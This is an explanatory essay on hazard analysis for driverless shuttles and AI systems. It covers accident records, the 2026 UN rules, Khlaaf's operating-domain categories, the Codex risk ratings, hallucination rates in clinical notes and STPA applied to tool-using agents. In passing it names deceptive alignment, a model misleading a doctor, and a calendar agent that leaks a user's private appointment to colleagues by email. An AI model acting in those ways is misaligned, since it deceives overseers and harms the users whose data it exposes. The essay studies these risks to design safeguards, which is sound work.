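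Records can also be wrong. In the worst accident in Cruise's history, the car registered a side impact, and the company at first classed the accident as minor based on its remote staff's assessment. According to Koopman, Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Anyone who updated a hazard list from these records would have learned little from the accident.

Near misses are more common than collisions, so they reveal more triggering conditions. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA analysed data that included 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those collisions caused an injury.

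A low number of incidents is poor evidence that few hazards remain, because it depends on how often the hazards cause incidents in total, not on how many hazards there are. One fleet might have a single hazard that causes an accident once in a million miles, and another might have 1,000 hazards that each cause one once in a billion miles. Both fleets average one accident per million miles, and both have a 61 per cent chance of driving 500,000 miles without one. If engineers correct the cause of each fleet's first accident, they remove all of the first fleet's risk but only a thousandth of the second's.

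Engineers can estimate how incomplete their list of causes is by checking how often causes recur. The chance that the next incident has a new cause is roughly the share of incidents so far whose cause has appeared only once, a rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If the shuttle has had 40 near misses and 12 of them had a cause that never recurred, the next near miss has about a 30 per cent chance of having a cause that is not yet on the list. The estimate holds only while the route, the traffic and the detector stay the same, so retraining the detector weakens it too.

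A familiar route can give false confidence. By the time of the Tempe accident, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a collision with a pedestrian, this would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of such collisions was below one in 17,000 trips. Operators could also take over, so the record would not have measured how well the software drove by itself.

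### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two instruments that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that countries have to write into their own law.

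GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in a registry of vehicle regulations, summarises the main duties under the global regulation. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and make a safety case that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task. It must also monitor vehicles after release and report on them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the January draft relied on the safety case rather than a single performance threshold.

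A safety management system is an auditable, company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. It has four parts: safety policies, risk management, continual checks that the safeguards work, and training and communication. After the Tempe accident, the NTSB recommended that Uber complete one. Uber had rarely checked the cabin videos, a failure of the third part that an auditor could have found by asking how often anyone watched them.

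The hazard analysis depends heavily on what counts as an unreasonable risk. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises wording that SAE International proposed for the accompanying guidance in May 2026. Under this wording, a performance problem would count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed an unreasonable risk "within the declared ODD". Manufacturers would then not have to treat every missed bounding box in every frame as a safety defect. But the wording could also exclude the case of a shuttle that fails to detect heavy rain and keeps driving outside its ODD, unless regulators treat the failure to detect the rain as a problem that began inside the ODD.

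UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, so it would cover the shuttle in a country that applies it.

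Elsewhere, national rules apply. In the United States, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for views on the draft global regulation, including how the US position might relate to future domestic action. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 for vehicles at automation Levels 3 and 4. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Union already had rules, available on EUR-Lex, under which authorities assess whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant hazards and manufacturers report data from vehicles in use.

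The accidents suggest two limits to the UN approach. Uber's car was a test vehicle, and rules for approving finished vehicles might not have covered it. Cruise already had to report accidents to NHTSA but left out the most important fact, so a reporting requirement also depends on companies giving complete accounts.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments in October 2026 that would require an emergency recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet, set measurable criteria for classifying incidents, and divide responsibilities between manufacturers and operators. That division could settle who has to act when the shuttle operator's staff notice glare from the new façade but only the manufacturer can retrain the detector.

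## General-purpose models without a fixed operating domain

Nobody can describe a large language model's work as briefly as the shuttle's, which is to carry passengers along 4 km of town road. The model's developer sells access to hospitals, banks, schools and programmers, and can't know most of their uses on the day of release. A hazard analysis of the model therefore has no list of situations to start from.

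Khlaaf concludes that engineers can assess risk only against stated conditions of use. General-purpose models have none, so assessing one as a whole means considering an unmanageable number of applications. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Each application of a model would likewise need its own operational design domain (ODD) and its own assessment, even when two applications share a hazard, because the hazard's causes and consequences may differ between them.

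### Five categories in place of roads and weather

Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing the ODD of an AI system. The right-hand column applies them to an invented example, a model that listens to a doctor's consultation and drafts the patient's note.

| Category | What it covers | Patient notes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health |
| Users and other people involved | Whoever uses the model, checks it, supplies its data or is affected by it | The doctor, the patient, the next doctor who reads the note |
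| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises or spreads | The transcript, and a screen on which a draft looks finished |
| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability, language and others | Patients whose speech the software often mishears |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | The medical record |

The analysts go through every subcategory and ask which hazards could arise from combinations of them. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin because its training data represent some groups poorly. In another, the people who label training data suffer lasting distress from the hateful material they have to read. A team that looked only at the finished product would probably overlook these workers.

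Khlaaf's lists of eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets give 1,064 combinations to consider for a single application, even before adding the vectors, although most of the combinations will be empty.

These categories also restrict operation less than a vehicle's ODD does. The shuttle can measure rainfall and stop at the limit, but the note-writing model has no equivalent measurement for "human health". If a doctor pastes in a solicitor's letter, the model will summarise that too. The categories help analysts find hazards, but the clinic still has to limit what the model is used on, for instance by accepting only recorded consultations as input.

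### Rating a model that writes code

Khlaaf rates each hazard with an index that combines severity and likelihood. It comes from a US military standard, and Khlaaf had already adapted it with colleagues at OpenAI for Codex, a language model that writes computer code. Some of their findings appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The full method followed from Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Their decision rules look like this:

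| Likelihood | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Major (3) | Minor (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable after review |
| Probable (B) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| Occasional (C) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| Remote (D) | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable |
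| Improbable (E) | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable |

Senior managers decide whether to accept an "undesirable" risk. Unlike an automotive rating, the index includes the probability that the hazard occurs, so the analysts need to estimate that probability.

The team tested what Codex could do before assessing its risks, an order they admit may seem backwards. Engineers who assess a brake already know roughly what it does and how it fails, but nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, it could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It produced no correct solution to problems that required synchronising several processes.

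The team used these results in its ratings. It rated the use of Codex to build a weapons or aerospace system as catastrophic but improbable (1E), because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. It rated two everyday hazards worse, at 2B, which is unacceptable. Codex could write code that discriminates against some groups, and it could respond to a programmer's buggy code by adding more bugs. The team expected controls such as usage policies and code-scanning tools to reduce both ratings to 2C.

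That improvement of one class is a judgement, since the team calls the effect of each control an open question. One entry looks wrong because it treats limits on how much a customer can use Codex as moving the weapons hazard from 1E to 3E. This lowers the hazard's severity and leaves its likelihood unchanged, but a usage limit doesn't make a weapon less deadly. The severity scale also has a problem, because its top class includes both death and "direct harm", which the team defines broadly enough to cover emotional injury from an abusive message.

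The team warned that the risk it rated 1E might grow as models improved. Current coding agents edit files and run commands by themselves, so nobody could reuse that rating today. Khlaaf later criticised the framework because its sources of hazard, such as "application" or "system design", were too general to guide a systematic search. The five categories are meant to correct this.

### How often does a patient note cause harm?

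The note-writing model has one stated use, so it should be a favourable case for Khlaaf's approach. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin and the draft says there is none. The analysts first have to choose a severity, but the reaction could be anything from a rash to death. Published scales differ even on how to rate a death. Khlaaf's scale rates any death as catastrophic, while *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reserves that rating for several deaths and rates a single death as major.

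In the same study, GPT-4 wrote 450 notes, mostly from mock consultations, and two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript. They found 191 hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the consultation, in 12,999 sentences, a rate of 1.47 per cent. Of these hallucinations, 84 could have changed the diagnosis or treatment, or nearly one for every five notes.

The rate of serious errors depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-4 produced one serious hallucination in one batch of 25 notes, but 25 serious hallucinations in another, where it first had to extract a list of facts. A third set of instructions led to no serious omissions in 25 notes. On the scale that Asgari and colleagues use, a rate below 1 per cent counts as very low, a "negligible or nearly negligible possibility". But finding no serious omissions in 25 notes rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates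 above about 11 per cent, and a rate of 11 per cent would count as medium. The researchers worked for the company that developed the software.

Other studies give very different figures, partly because they count different things. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a pilot study in which 11.5 per cent of 356 notes contained a hallucination and 5.3 per cent contained an error that could have done serious harm if left uncorrected. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47 per cent of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, but this figure can't be converted into a share of notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average doesn't rule out rare, dangerous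 errors.

Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) report in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. They also cite a review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*. Only two of those studies tested a model on data from another institution, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

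Even a reliable error rate would not be the likelihood of harm, because the doctor reads the draft before signing it. Suppose that 5.3 per cent of drafts contain a dangerous error, and that one in ten of the errors the doctor overlooks injures the patient. (Apart from the 5.3 per cent, these figures are illustrative.)

| Share of dangerous errors the doctor overlooks | Notes that lead to an injury | Injuries in 20,000 notes | Likelihood class |
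|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.27% | 53 | Occasional |
| One in twenty | 0.027% | 5 | Remote |

If the analysts class the injury as major, the risk is undesirable in the first row and acceptable after review in the second. The result therefore depends on how carefully tired doctors read, which Asgari and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure because no treating doctor took part. The "occasional" class is also ambiguous, because Khlaaf defines it as a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten, or as something that "will occur several times". By the second definition, five injuries a year would also be occasional.

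Khlaaf calls the likelihood of failures in AI systems an open problem and leaves it outside the framework. Naming a specific use makes it possible to measure that likelihood. A clinic that compared 3,000 signed notes with the recordings and found no dangerous error could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 notes contains such an error. Such a check would be expensive but possible. The result would hold only for that clinic, that version of the model and those instructions, and the developer may replace the model a month later.

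### Harm when the model does what its designers wanted

Developers of language models often describe their safety work as alignment, which means making a model's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Khlaaf classifies alignment as a system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do. A system can meet its requirements and still do harm. For example, an automated car can reach the correct lane but cut off a motorcyclist.

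Asgari and colleagues' instructions asked for "ultra-concise" patient notes, and a model following that instruction may leave out a passing remark about chest pain. A note can also do harm when it is accurate and shared with the patient as the clinic intended. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that her partner hits her. The model records this correctly, the clinic publishes the note in her patient app, and her partner reads it on the tablet they share.

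A model with the right values might have foreseen the danger, but only if it had information about the shared tablet, which nobody mentioned in the consultation. Khlaaf argues that even well-intentioned specifications need a separate risk assessment, because complex systems have unknown ways of failing. That seems right for the clinic. Alignment still matters there, since a model that tried to mislead the doctor would undermine the main safeguard against a false note.

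### Dangers that follow the model into every use

Assessment by use misses deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon will ignore the stated purpose of a model that can provide it, and excluding weapons from the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't remove the knowledge from the model. Most of the model's uses also don't exist yet when the developer has to decide whether to release it.

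Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, test for particular dangerous capabilities. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes their safety frameworks as "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Such tests can be very efficient, because if a model truly can't help with a weapon, it can't do so in any application, and developers don't need to list the applications.

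The reliability of the conclusion depends on the quality of the test. Asgari and colleagues changed only the instructions and workflow, and the number of serious hallucinations ranged from one to 25. A weapons test with unhelpful instructions could underestimate a model's capability just as badly. If the model does have the capability, the risk also depends on who has access to the model and what else they would need.

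Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases based on these tests for presenting a model as safe merely because its developer found nothing wrong with it before release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because their test flights succeeded. A similar approach to language models would start with decisions about training, such as how to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

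Their own case study nevertheless includes two hazardous events that belong to the model itself: the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which supports such cases, requires each one to specify the conditions under which its argument is valid, so the two sides are closer than their criticisms suggest.

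The approaches mostly cover different risks. A weapons test would not reveal the missing penicillin allergy, and the clinic has neither the means nor a reason to test for weapons. They conflict when one is substituted for the other, such as when a developer offers its capability results as evidence that the model is safe for patients. They can also support each other. For Codex, the capability tests provided the estimate of how likely the weapons hazard was.

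### Agents that choose their own steps

The note-writing model only produces text. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as email, a web browser or other programs. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), it decides by itself when to use a tool, which tool to use and what input to give it. Each result then influences its next step.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands, to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason. The harm in this case came from combining two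 actions that were harmless on their own, reading the calendar and sending an email.

The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values and how the agent could violate it. This gave them two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user allows it, and everyone invited must hear promptly about any change. They turned these into rules about the tools. Private data may not flow into an email to someone who isn't entitled to it, and the agent must email each participant after every change. A program outside the agent would check each step and either allow it, block it or ask the user.

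They tested the rules on a formal model, using software that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found a leak without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the calendar wrongly marks the appointment as public, the rule lets it through.

STPA has also found hazards outside the language model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied it to a research agent inside an AI company and found organisational and human causes of harm alongside technical ones. The paper compared its results with a safety case that was only a sketch, so it's unclear how much a good expert workshop would have missed. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own hazard analysis tool and found, among other hazards, that a tampered system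 description could steer the analysis.

All three analyses concern a system with a known purpose. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they consider it difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Their reasoning is close to Khlaaf's argument, but they arrived at it from a practical problem in software.

Stating the operating domain in advance also does less to limit hazards when the model is an agent. Suppose the clinic lets its note-writing model order tests, email patients and change prescriptions. Its purpose is still to deal with consultations, but when the doctor says "we might stop the tablets", it could cancel the prescription. With more tools, the possible sequences of actions quickly become too numerous to analyse one by one. Three tools allow 243 sequences of five steps, and 30 tools allow 24.3 million.

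The clinic would do better to define the domain by actions and data. It could let the agent read one patient's record and write a draft, and require the doctor to confirm any change to a prescription. This rule covers every sequence. But it doesn't guard against false statements in the draft, and the doctor may come to approve changes as routinely as the shuttle's operator approves restarts.

For a general-purpose agent, even a list of permitted actions may restrict very little. A coding agent that is allowed to run commands can do almost anything the computer can do, so its operators have to control which files, accounts and network connections it can reach. They also have to watch for new tools, which common standards now make easy to connect. Each new tool can take the agent outside the conditions that the analysts considered, even though its instructions and model stay the same.
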